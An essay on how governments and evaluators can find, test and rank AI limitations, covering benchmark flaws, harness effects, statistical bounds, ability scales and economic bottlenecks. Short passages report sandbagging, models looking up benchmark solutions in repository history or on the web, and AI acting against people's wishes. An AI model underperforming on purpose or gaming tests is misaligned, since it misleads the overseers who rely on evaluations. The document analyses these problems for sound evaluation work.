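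How often experts mention a limitation is a poor guide to its importance. Cremer chose her interviewees for the variety of their arguments and did not try to measure how common each view was. Evaluators can use such interviews to find limitations they could measure, but they need another method to rank them.

### The dispute over scale

Cremer's interviewees disagreed about how long the limitations would last. Optimists thought deep learning might already contain the main ingredients of human-level intelligence, and that more data, more computing power and steady improvements could remove most of the gaps. They expected abilities such as reasoning and planning to appear as systems grew. Pessimists thought researchers still lacked essential insights. Many of them drew on the study of animal intelligence and argued that deep learning needs disproportionately more data for each new thing it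 has to handle.

The pessimists' case was not new. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls writing in 2012 that deep learning was only part of building intelligent machines, partly because it had no way to represent causal relationships. *Deep learning* (2018), a blog post about the criticisms, describes ten limitations that Marcus listed that year, when he suggested that the field might be about to hit a wall. It also describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that causal analysis was an essential step towards human-level reasoning.

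Cremer traced much of the disagreement to five open questions:

- **Abstraction:** do neural networks form general concepts, or do they only pick up surface patterns?
- **Generalisation:** if a network does well on new examples that resemble its training data, is that a reason to expect success on examples that don't?
- **Explanatory models:** does an intelligent system need a compact model of what causes what, and can deep learning produce one?
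- **Planning:** will a system learn to plan far ahead if developers train it in a sufficiently complex environment?
- **Intervention:** must a system learn by acting on the real world and observing the results, and can deep learning support this?

Progress since 2020 has supported the optimists on many of the listed skills. Developers trained much larger networks on much more data, and systems based on deep learning can now write fluently, answer questions about images and prove theorems, so these skills did not require a replacement for deep learning.

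It's less clear that scale alone was responsible. Developers also began to train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and to connect them to tools such as search engines and calculators. These changes can be described either as the steady improvements that optimists predicted or as the insights that pessimists thought were missing. Neither description lets us predict whether more changes like these will overcome the remaining limitations, such as the lack of continual learning.

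A government can include disputed abilities in its list without first deciding which experts are right. The disagreement is a reason to include them, since a test is often most useful when the answer is uncertain. Cremer suggests that pessimists set tasks whose solution by a system would make them more optimistic, and that optimists then try to solve those tasks with deep learning. If both sides agree on the task beforehand, neither can easily dismiss the result. For planning, the task might be a game that no system could win by following simple rules of thumb.

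### Samples of real work

Evaluators can avoid arguments about the nature of intelligence by testing AI systems on samples of work. They give a system a task that people are paid to do and judge whether the result is good enough.

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, is a well-known example. It covers 44 occupations in nine sectors that contribute heavily to American economic output. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task requires a finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's product with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and graders rated its products as good as or better than the expert's in nearly half of the comparisons. Later models have scored higher.

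A GDPval score is much closer to what a labour ministry wants to know than a score for working memory. But workers also have to discover what needs doing, ask for missing information and deal with clients who change their minds. GDPval's original tasks came with full instructions and required a single answer. They were also drawn from occupations in which people work mainly at a computer. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can do well-specified office tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can do whole jobs.

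Work samples are also poor at explaining failure. The OECD points out that most tasks draw on several abilities, which AI may have to very different degrees. Suppose a system writes a care plan that includes a penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. The system may have failed to recognise the drug as a penicillin, missed the allergy on page 40 of the notes, or read that page and lost track of it. An evaluator can find out which by changing the task. If the system avoids the error when the allergy appears on page 1, the problem is probably with handling long documents, not medical knowledge. The evaluator can then match the failure to an entry in a catalogue of abilities.

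Records of how people use AI are a cheaper source of work samples. The OECD describes Anthropic's Economic Index, for which Handa and colleagues matched millions of conversations with Claude to tasks in O*NET, an American database of occupations. Such records can reveal uses that no expert thought of. They reveal limitations less well, because people seldom ask a chatbot to do something they believe it can't do, and they may not notice when it fails. The records also omit all work people do away from a chat window.

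Any sample of tasks from 2025 may be a poor guide to the jobs of 2040, particularly if AI changes how people divide up the work. A programme that runs for decades would have to collect new samples regularly and keep some old ones for comparison.

### Working backwards from a harm

Some dangerous abilities don't appear in any job description. To find them, evaluators can describe a harm and list what someone would need in order to cause it. Cremer and Whittlestone applied their method for finding early warning signs to AI that could undermine democracy.

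Suppose the harm is a campaign of fake online supporters that changes the result of a local election. The organisers would have to find undecided voters, write to them persuasively, keep hundreds of invented people consistent for months, and avoid detection. Evaluators could design a test for each step. For example, they could measure how far an AI system's messages change people's stated views, or how long the system can play an invented person before someone who talks to it regularly becomes suspicious.

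The most useful tests cover steps that are now slow, expensive or dependent on scarce skills. In this case, that is probably the months of consistent conversation, which would otherwise require a large staff. If the organisers could already buy lists of undecided voters cheaply, better AI would make little difference there, so that step wouldn't need a test.

This method is better than the others at connecting an ability to a decision, because the reason the ability matters is already part of the description of the harm. Its main weakness is that it depends on imagination. A group that thinks only about elections will not list the abilities needed for financial fraud. It also tends to miss harms without a culprit, such as people slowly losing a skill because AI does the work for them. And it doesn't identify any benefits, so it could leave a government ignorant of AI's uses even if it knows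 the dangers very well.

*Canaries in Technology Mines*, by Cremer and Whittlestone, cautions that a better understanding of the milestones towards advanced AI may also help people reach them. They advise identifying the key milestones with care and telling the researchers who drive AI forward about the risks of reaching them. The worry applies most strongly to lists of dangerous abilities. A government may want to describe the harm and publish the test results but keep the detailed steps confidential.

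### Strengths that belong on the list

People who list what to measure tend to ask what AI can't do, so they can overlook its strengths. Yet many effects of AI come from things it already does well, and some strengths make up for limitations.

Language models have broader knowledge than any person and can work in many languages. In mathematics and coding, they benefit because computers can check many of the answers. The OECD credits older, rule-following symbolic systems with superhuman performance in logistics planning and in model checking, which verifies that a design behaves as intended in every possible state.

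A low success rate may not be a serious limitation if a system can make many attempts quickly. Suppose a system solves a type of problem in only 1 of 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent and a computer can check each answer, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one correct solution. If a person has to check every answer, the same system may be useless. Evaluators should therefore record the success rate along with the time and money needed to make and check each attempt. Speed also depends on the task. In the test by Hendrycks and co-authors, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored only 30 out of 100 for speed, although chatbots can write a page faster than any person.

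AI systems can be copied, which has no real equivalent in human work. Training a second accountant takes years, while a company with one AI system that can do accountancy can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the computers. A limitation that one system overcomes can therefore disappear across a whole industry at once. Copies also share their mistakes. If a thousand human inspectors examine a thousand bridges, some will probably notice an unusual kind of crack, but a thousand copies of a model that doesn't recognise the crack could miss it on every bridge. Evaluators can learn little about shared mistakes by testing a single copy, so they would need to examine whether different copies, and different companies' models, fail on the same cases.

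Some AI strengths lie outside human ability. The OECD distinguishes AI that does human tasks faster or more accurately from AI that does things people cannot do at all, which it compares to a microscope. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is an example of the second kind. The OECD's scales end at full human ability and do not yet cover such systems, although the OECD says future versions may. Until then, evaluators will have to find these strengths in other ways, such as asking scientists which AI results they could not have obtained themselves.

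### Turning a vague limitation into a milestone

Many entries on such a list will be too vague to test. Suppose a health ministry keeps hearing that AI "does not understand cause and effect". Marcus and Pearl raised this problem, and Cremer includes causal reasoning in a list of AI's limitations, but the ministry could not tell from the quoted phrase whether a new system had overcome it.

A simple way to start is to take any stated limitation of AI and treat overcoming it as a warning sign, as a contributor to *What achievements have people claimed will be warning signs*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, suggests. For example, if "current methods can't build good causal models", then the warning sign is an AI that can build them. Cremer and Whittlestone's version is a little more precise, because it says that AI should be able to detect causal relations in data and generalise from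 them. But two people could still look at the same system and disagree about whether it does.

The ministry can make more progress by asking what it would use the ability for. Suppose it wants help judging whether health programmes work. Evaluators could then write a computer simulation of clinics, some of which send patients text reminders. Because they wrote the simulation, they would know that the reminders' true effect is to reduce missed appointments by two percentage points.

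They can also include a confounder that could mislead the system, such as clinic staffing. For example, patients at well-staffed clinics might miss 10% of appointments without reminders and 8% with them, while patients at poorly staffed clinics miss 22% and 20%. If 90% of the clinics that send reminders are well staffed and 90% of those that don't are poorly staffed, patients miss 9.2% of appointments at clinics with reminders and 20.8% at clinics without them. A system that simply compares these two groups will report an effect of 11.6 points, nearly six times the true effect of 2 points. To get the right answer, it has to compare clinics with similar staffing.

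One such puzzle would prove little, since the system might have seen it in a textbook. The evaluators could make 100 simulated programmes with different topics and different traps. In 80 of them, the data would be sufficient to work out the effect. In the other 20, they would leave out something essential, such as the staffing levels, so that the correct response is that the data cannot settle the question. The milestone could then read as follows:

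*Given data from 100 simulated health programmes that it has not seen before, and ordinary statistical software, an AI system estimates the effect to within one percentage point in at least 72 of the 80 solvable cases, and recognises at least 18 of the 20 unsolvable ones, at a cost of no more than $10 per case.*

Anyone can now check whether a system has reached the milestone. A system that always gives a confident number will fail the 20 unsolvable cases. The price limit keeps the milestone relevant to a ministry with an ordinary budget. The figures of 72 and 18 both correspond to 90%. That threshold is a guess, and the ministry should replace it with one based on the consequences of a wrong answer. It should also give the same cases to its own analysts, because they may not reach 90% either.

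The milestone is much narrower than the original complaint. A system could pass and still be unable to work out why a pump has stopped, so a ministry that cares about pumps needs another milestone. Getting a clear answer requires this narrowing, and several clear milestones are usually better than one that nobody can apply.

A current system might well pass. The ministry could then stop repeating that AI cannot reason about causes in this kind of data, and could spend its money on something else. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the system might lack the ability or the evaluators might have made a mistake in the simulation, the instructions or the scoring.

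## Telling a real limitation from a faulty test

If an AI system gets only 20 of the 80 solvable cases right in the health ministry's test of causal reasoning, the cases may be broken, the harness may limit the system, the budget may be too small, or the system may refuse to answer. Evaluators should rule out these explanations before the ministry concludes that AI cannot yet judge whether health programmes work. They should do so in roughly that order, since there is no point in improving the harness for a case that nobody could solve.

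In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) gives the example of an intelligence test that works well for people. A dog would score zero on it, partly because dogs can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence.

### Checking the tasks

A task is broken if a correct answer can fail it or a wrong answer can pass. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024, has many such tasks. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in open-source software. The model changes the code, and a program then runs tests the model has not seen.

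OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark's problems. By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required details the model had no way of knowing. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution with another name failed. Other tests checked for features missing from the description. In one case the description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

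About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. If nobody could pass them honestly, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%, so the best models were already close to the ceiling. The ceiling may be lower still, because OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved consistently.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Human engineers counted 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set by a LessWrong contributor, reports that 15% to 24% are unsolvable. OpenAI's figure also includes tasks whose tests are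 so weak that incomplete solutions pass.

The health ministry can check its own cases much more easily. If its analysts also fail when given only the materials the AI system receives, the cases are probably flawed. The ministry should also give the scoring program some correct answers in unusual formats and some plausible wrong ones, to see whether it scores them correctly.

### Checking the harness

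Sound tasks can still give a misleading score if the harness hides an ability. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans, who can solve all the games.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which surprised the company because the model had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two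 settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises a long record instead of cutting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, found an even larger effect in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the newer model at six levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserved the model's hidden reasoning and used compaction.

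| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

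The model is the same in every row. An evaluator who had run only the standard harness at low effort would have reported a serious limitation that almost disappears with the other harness.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A ministry that wants to know what AI can do should give more weight to the Provider Adapter result, since users of the product will have those features too. But it should not compare one model's Provider Adapter score with another's standard score. The technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, did this when they compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.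 On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, although ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real situations.

Sometimes a harness gives a model abilities that the human testers lacked. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, the model built maze solvers and planning programs. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

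Large effects of this kind also occur outside games. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software weaknesses of a common type. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Evaluators can guard against these errors by running at least two harnesses, one generic and one with the developer's recommended settings. They should first check that their set-up works by reproducing a published score, as the Center for AI Safety did with GPT-5.4 in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It also helps to read the records of failed attempts for signs of a fault, such as a system repeatedly rediscovering the same fact, probably because it has lost its notes.

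### Checking the budget and refusals

Astra's results on the standard harness also depended heavily on how much reasoning the evaluators allowed. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum, yet it did better with no reasoning than at low effort. The maximum-effort run also cost less than the low-effort run, perhaps because a model that plans better wastes fewer moves. Evaluators need to try several settings because results at one don't reliably predict results at the others.

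If the score is still rising at the largest budget evaluators can afford, they have not found the system's limit. If the score stays level after the budget has doubled several times, spending more with that harness probably won't help. The health ministry's milestone allows only $10 per case, but the ministry should also record the system's results at $100. If the system succeeds at $100, the problem is cost, which developers may fix much sooner than they could add a missing ability.

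Refusals are easier to detect. Developers train models to decline some requests, and a model that declines to write an attack program gets the same score of zero as one that can't write it. Evaluators should count refusals separately. For dangerous abilities, they may need a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it (train it further on the skill being tested). Barnett and Thiergart recommend both, but warn that the results are reassuring only if attackers can't steal the model and do the same.

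A system might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning on correct examples may bring out the hidden ability. However, this works only where people have examples, so they can't use it to train a model to demonstrate an unknown method of breaking into computers.

### How much thirty failures can rule out

Even after all these checks, a run of failures may be bad luck. Say that evaluators give a system 30 independent attempts at breaking into a simulated bank network, and every attempt fails. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

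*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 9.5%. A system with that rate would fail all 30 attempts in one out of twenty such tests.

An attacker with a 9.5% success rate can keep trying. The chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.905^50, or about 0.7%, so the attacker would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. The 30 failures are therefore compatible with either a harmless system or a very dangerous one.

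To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, the evaluators would need 299 attempts with no successes. To show that an attacker with 50 attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding even once, they would need about 1,422. If the system refused 12 of the original 30 requests, only 18 attempts test its ability, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 9.5% to 15.3%.

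These figures assume that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. A system might always break into one of ten types of network and never into the other nine. Its average success rate across the ten would be 10%, but retrying on the other nine would not help. Evaluators can distinguish this system from one with a 10% chance on every network by running many attempts on each of many tasks.

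### Checking a high score

High scores need checking too, because a system may have seen the tasks before, found a shortcut, or trained on tasks so similar that its skill doesn't extend beyond them.

OpenAI suspected that tasks had leaked when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its auditors considered almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included the version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original solution or specific details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

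The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the software's stored history. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on the test came from looking up the solution in that history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%, so the model could apparently pass most of those tasks without looking anything up, although it may have memorised some of the solutions.

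The scores on SWE-bench Pro were suspicious even without this evidence. Leading models had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and leaks or copying may explain others.

As an example of a shortcut, Burden describes a system that could judge whether film reviews are positive by finding the film's name and looking up its average rating, without understanding the review. To catch this, evaluators can edit the reviews slightly so that the correct answer changes. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes a similar method for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Each task would come with several altered versions, each designed to strain a different ability. If an agent does well on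 the original task but badly on the altered versions, its original score is misleadingly high.

Narrow training is harder to detect because the system does have a skill, but a narrower one than the score suggests. Burden compares it to chmess, a game invented by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that differs from chess in a few rules. An excellent chmess player may be poor at chess. The best check is a set of new tasks from a different source. The health ministry could ask a university that had no part in the original test to write 20 more cases, and keep them private.

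### When evaluators can claim that an ability is missing

A genuine success proves that a system can do a task under the conditions of the test, but a failure has many possible explanations, and evaluators can never be sure they have thought of them all. Barnett and Thiergart therefore describe evaluations as lower bounds on what a system can do. The lower bound applies only to the tasks tested. A system that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of similar questions, but it may do much better or worse in a real attack.

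Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that current evaluations cannot establish upper bounds because no method can tell evaluators whether they have brought out a system's best performance. They are right about what a system could do with any harness and any amount of further training, but policymakers seldom need to know that. The health ministry wants to know whether its own analysts will get reliable answers this year, using ordinary tools and $10 per case. Evaluators can support a negative answer by trying much harder than the analysts would, with better prompts, more money and fine-tuning, and still not getting reliable answers.

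Barnett and Thiergart accept a similar argument about misuse in principle. If evaluators are better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous help from a model, their failure is good evidence that attackers will fail too. But Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a government's intelligence service, and they lose most of their advantage once anyone can download the model. The argument also doesn't cover an AI system that acts on its own against people's wishes, since it might use abilities that no evaluator discovered.

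Evaluators should also check whether failures increase with difficulty. If a system solves nearly all the cases with one misleading factor, half of those with two and none of those with four, its limit is probably around two. If it fails easy and hard cases equally often, evaluators should suspect that the test is faulty. A claim that a system lacks an ability is also more convincing if fine-tuning on similar cases doesn't help, or if the system plainly lacks something the task requires, such as a way to store information between sessions. Someone could add the missing part later, so the claim should specify the system, tools, budget and date.

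### Rating tasks by their demands

Comparing easy and hard cases requires a measure of difficulty. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) built one that applies to many different tests. They wrote 18 scales for the demands of a question, such as logical reasoning, attention, or knowledge of natural sciences. Each runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. They then had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales.

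To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its success rate at each level, using only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher than that level. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Unlike an ordinary score, this figure should barely change if someone adds harder questions to the test.

The ratings can explain puzzling scores. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 61.8% on the easier part of a mathematics olympiad benchmark and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA required less reasoning than the olympiad problems, but it also required scientific knowledge that the model lacked. A developer who wanted to improve the GPQA score should therefore work on knowledge first. Someone who treated both as reasoning tests might wrongly conclude that GPQA required slightly more reasoning.

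Such mixtures are very common. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of 20 benchmarks covered a wide range of the abilities its creators named and made few other demands. None did both. For example, the creators of a civil service examination benchmark describe it as a test of logical reasoning, but its demands for knowledge of applied and social sciences stood out most.

Two of the 18 scales in the preprint by Zhou and colleagues (2025) measure features that make a question harder or easier without changing the ability it requires. One rates how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a familiar one. The other rates its length. They give the example of a question with ten simple additions that counts as a success only if all ten are correct. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of such questions, although it can add quite well.

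The best evidence for the method is that it predicts success on individual questions. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on the ratings and tested it on new questions. Given one question that an AI model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for kinds of task missing from its training data and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the questions' text did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

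A figure of 75% is useful for choosing between models but too low for deciding whether to trust one with a patient's medication. The definition of ability has a similar weakness, because a model with an ability of 4 still fails half the questions at level 4. The study also covered only text and had few questions at level 5 or above. The most successful model it tested was OpenAI's o1 from 2024, so someone needs to repeat the study with current systems.

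The choice of scales is also open to dispute. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that the researchers defined the abilities in advance instead of discovering them from data, so if machines have an important ability that people have never named, it won't have a scale. But abilities discovered from data tend to change whenever researchers add new models, which would make it much harder to compare results over decades. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters, though it may seem odd to let a model assign them.

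The levels also don't show how an AI system compares with people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to fix this by estimating what share of the world's population could answer each question. Most test takers are not typical of that population, so the method uses a language model to adjust for the difference. The accuracy of the results depends on that adjustment.

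The most serious objection for policy is that the published profiles describe models without the tools and memory they have in real use. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) acknowledges this about its own profiles. For example, a program that tracks objects can make up for a model's tendency to forget those it can no longer see. Astra's results on the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses suggest that such additions can greatly affect performance. A ministry that uses demand ratings should therefore apply them to the tasks, then test the complete system its staff would use.

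## Ranking limitations by what would change if they were overcome

After these checks, evaluators may still have dozens of real limitations to choose from and enough money to test only a few. It makes more sense to rank them by what would change if they were overcome than by how hard they are. Those changes include the other abilities that would follow, the work AI could then do, and the policies governments would have to revise. For example, forgetting every client's instructions overnight would rank above being unable to write a good Latin sonnet, because it prevents a system from replacing a bookkeeper, however good its arithmetic is, while the lack of Latin sonnets would inconvenience very few people.

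### Mapping which abilities depend on which

Cremer and Whittlestone look for the limitations that hold back the most other advances. Their method has three steps:

1. Experts name the milestones that AI has yet to reach on the way to some important event.
2. They draw a dependency map, a diagram of which abilities must advance before others can. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. Experts can also give it a stricter meaning, such as that B is impossible without A.
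3. They pick out the "canaries", which take their name from the birds that coal miners used as a warning of bad air. A canary is a milestone with unusually many outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck that blocks the way to a very important milestone.

For the second step, Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a workshop in which several groups with mixed expertise each draw a map. The organisers combine the parts the maps share, lead a discussion of the rest, and hold a vote if people still disagree. Experts can also give each arrow a weight, making it possible to simulate how an advance would spread through the map. Cremer and Whittlestone left weights out of their own example because their interviewees described AI's limitations in very general terms.

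That example concerns human-level AI, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They started from the limitations that Cremer's 25 interviewees had named and drew the arrows themselves. They identified two canaries from their 2020 map and added a third in 2021.

The first canary is symbol-like representation, the ability to break what the system perceives into separate pieces and recombine them, as a student who understands *x* in one equation can use it in another. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts and flexible memory all depended on it.

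Flexible memory, the second canary, means storing knowledge in a form that the system can retrieve and update later. It has five outgoing arrows.

| Ability that flexible memory would support | Cremer and Whittlestone's reason |
|---|---|
| Reinterpreting old information | The system has to find what it stored and alter it |
| Learning from changing data | The system has to store, retrieve and modify earlier data as new data arrive |
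| Continual learning | The same reason |
| Acting where rewards come long after actions | The system has to remember what it did and what followed, and keep updating its best guess |
| Reasoning by analogy | The system has to compare what it observes with stored representations of earlier observations |

The third canary is "positing unobservables", the ability to use concepts not visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions. On the map, it depends on forming concepts, and causal reasoning depends on it.

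These canaries have since turned out differently from one another. Systems based on deep learning can now handle grammar and mathematical proof, two of the abilities that symbol-like representation was supposed to support. Perhaps the networks formed such representations during training, or never needed them for these abilities. We can't find out which by testing what a system can do, so the symbol-like representation canary could not have served as a warning.

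Flexible memory is still largely missing. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), concludes from evidence up to October 2025 that leading systems were excellent at processing and retrieving large volumes of data but mostly lacked continual learning. In 2020 Cremer and Whittlestone proposed studying whether better memory improves performance in environments with unclear or delayed rewards. ARC Prize's comparison of two harnesses on puzzle games comes close to that experiment. GPT-6 Astra did much better when the harness preserved its reasoning and summarised long records. This is some evidence for the map's arrow from memory to performance in such environments, although the tests were only games and the software around the model provided part of the memory.

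The evidence on unobservables is mixed. Hobbs and colleagues say that systems at roughly the 2025 level can analyse social situations in writing but cannot take part smoothly in a group conversation. Cremer and Whittlestone's definition covers both number and intention, and a system could easily handle one but not the other, so evaluators would have to split this canary before monitoring it.

Arrow counts also depend on how finely the list is divided. In the table, learning from changing data and continual learning are so similar that one reason covers both, so flexible memory may really have four outgoing arrows. Dividing a list more finely around a favourite topic makes that topic look more important. Another problem is that some arrows lead to abilities AI already has. An arrow to grammar, for example, has no value as a warning today. Evaluators can reduce both problems by merging near-duplicates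 and counting only abilities that AI still lacks and that bear on some decision.

Cremer and Whittlestone expect any map to need revision as researchers break vague milestones into smaller ones and discover new connections. They rightly don't treat a map drawn by two people as a forecast. They still prefer an uncertain map to none, because officials would otherwise rely on individual scholars' guesses, which are probably wrong more often. Their preference seems right as long as the map only guides what to monitor. A government that cut funding for everything outside the map would take a much larger risk.

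### Why the last missing ability can matter most

A bottleneck can be important even if it has only one outgoing arrow. The reason is easiest to see in a job with a fixed set of tasks that must all be finished.

Say that the job takes a person *T* hours, and AI takes over a share *f* of it at no cost in time. The person still has to work (1 − *f*)*T* hours, so the job speeds up by a factor of

*T* / ((1 − *f*)*T*) = 1 / (1 − *f*).

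Computer engineers know this as a case of Amdahl's law. For an audit that takes 100 hours, it gives the following results.

| Share automated | Hours left per audit | Speed-up | Audits per 1,000 hours of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

In a 100-hour audit, automating the first nine hours makes the auditor about 10% faster. Going from 90 automated hours to 99 makes the auditor ten times faster, because the remaining work falls from ten hours to one. If AI can do everything except question a finance director who is hiding something, that skill limits how many audits the firm can complete, and better arithmetic will barely help.

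Automating the last nine hours matters more than automating the first nine only if the firm uses the time it saves to do more audits. If its clients want just ten audits a year, either one saves 90 hours a year. The effect is therefore strongest for work that people would want much more of if it were cheaper. That may include medical research, but it probably doesn't include audits that companies order only because the law requires them.

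The formula also assumes that AI's share of the work takes no human time, which is rarely true. If a person spends six minutes checking each hour's worth of automated work, the speed-up at 90% automation falls from 10 to 5.3, and at 99% it falls from 100 to 9.2. At that point, reliability would be the limitation to test, because the firm would gain little from automating the last hour, whereas a system reliable enough to need only 36 seconds of checking instead of six minutes would raise the speed-up to about 50.

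Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies and call the slow tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026) study several important American sectors in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft whose numbers may change. They find that the productivity of machines and other capital on individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. In their account, automation helps mainly by shifting a growing share of tasks to machines that improve quickly, and the tasks that remain with people then hold back growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) traces this result to an elasticity of substitution below one, which means that doing more of one task, such as taking X-rays, makes up poorly for doing too little of another, such as setting bones.

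The predicted effects are small. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) quotes figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable after 2100. Many AI researchers and executives expect large effects within years or decades, and Coey attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will accelerate only once AI can do the vast majority of the tasks that are now weak links. His example is that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

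Other economists doubt that weak links will hold back growth for so long. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The dispute therefore depends partly on how quickly AI takes over the tasks that people still have to do. Evaluators can measure this, and they will learn more about it by testing AI on those tasks than on the ones it already does well.

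Jones points out that weak links may speed up AI's risks even while they slow its benefits, because an economy that needs every link suffers badly when someone breaks one. A system that was superhuman only at software engineering could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. So a limitation that ranks low for its economic effects may rank near the top for security. But attacks can have weak links too. If making a weapon takes ten difficult steps and AI helps with nine, the attacker may still fail at the tenth.

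### When the job does not stay fixed

Employers rearrange work when they get a new tool, which can make the simple formula badly wrong. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a model in which the gains from AI depend on the order of tasks in a workflow as well as on the share of tasks AI can do.

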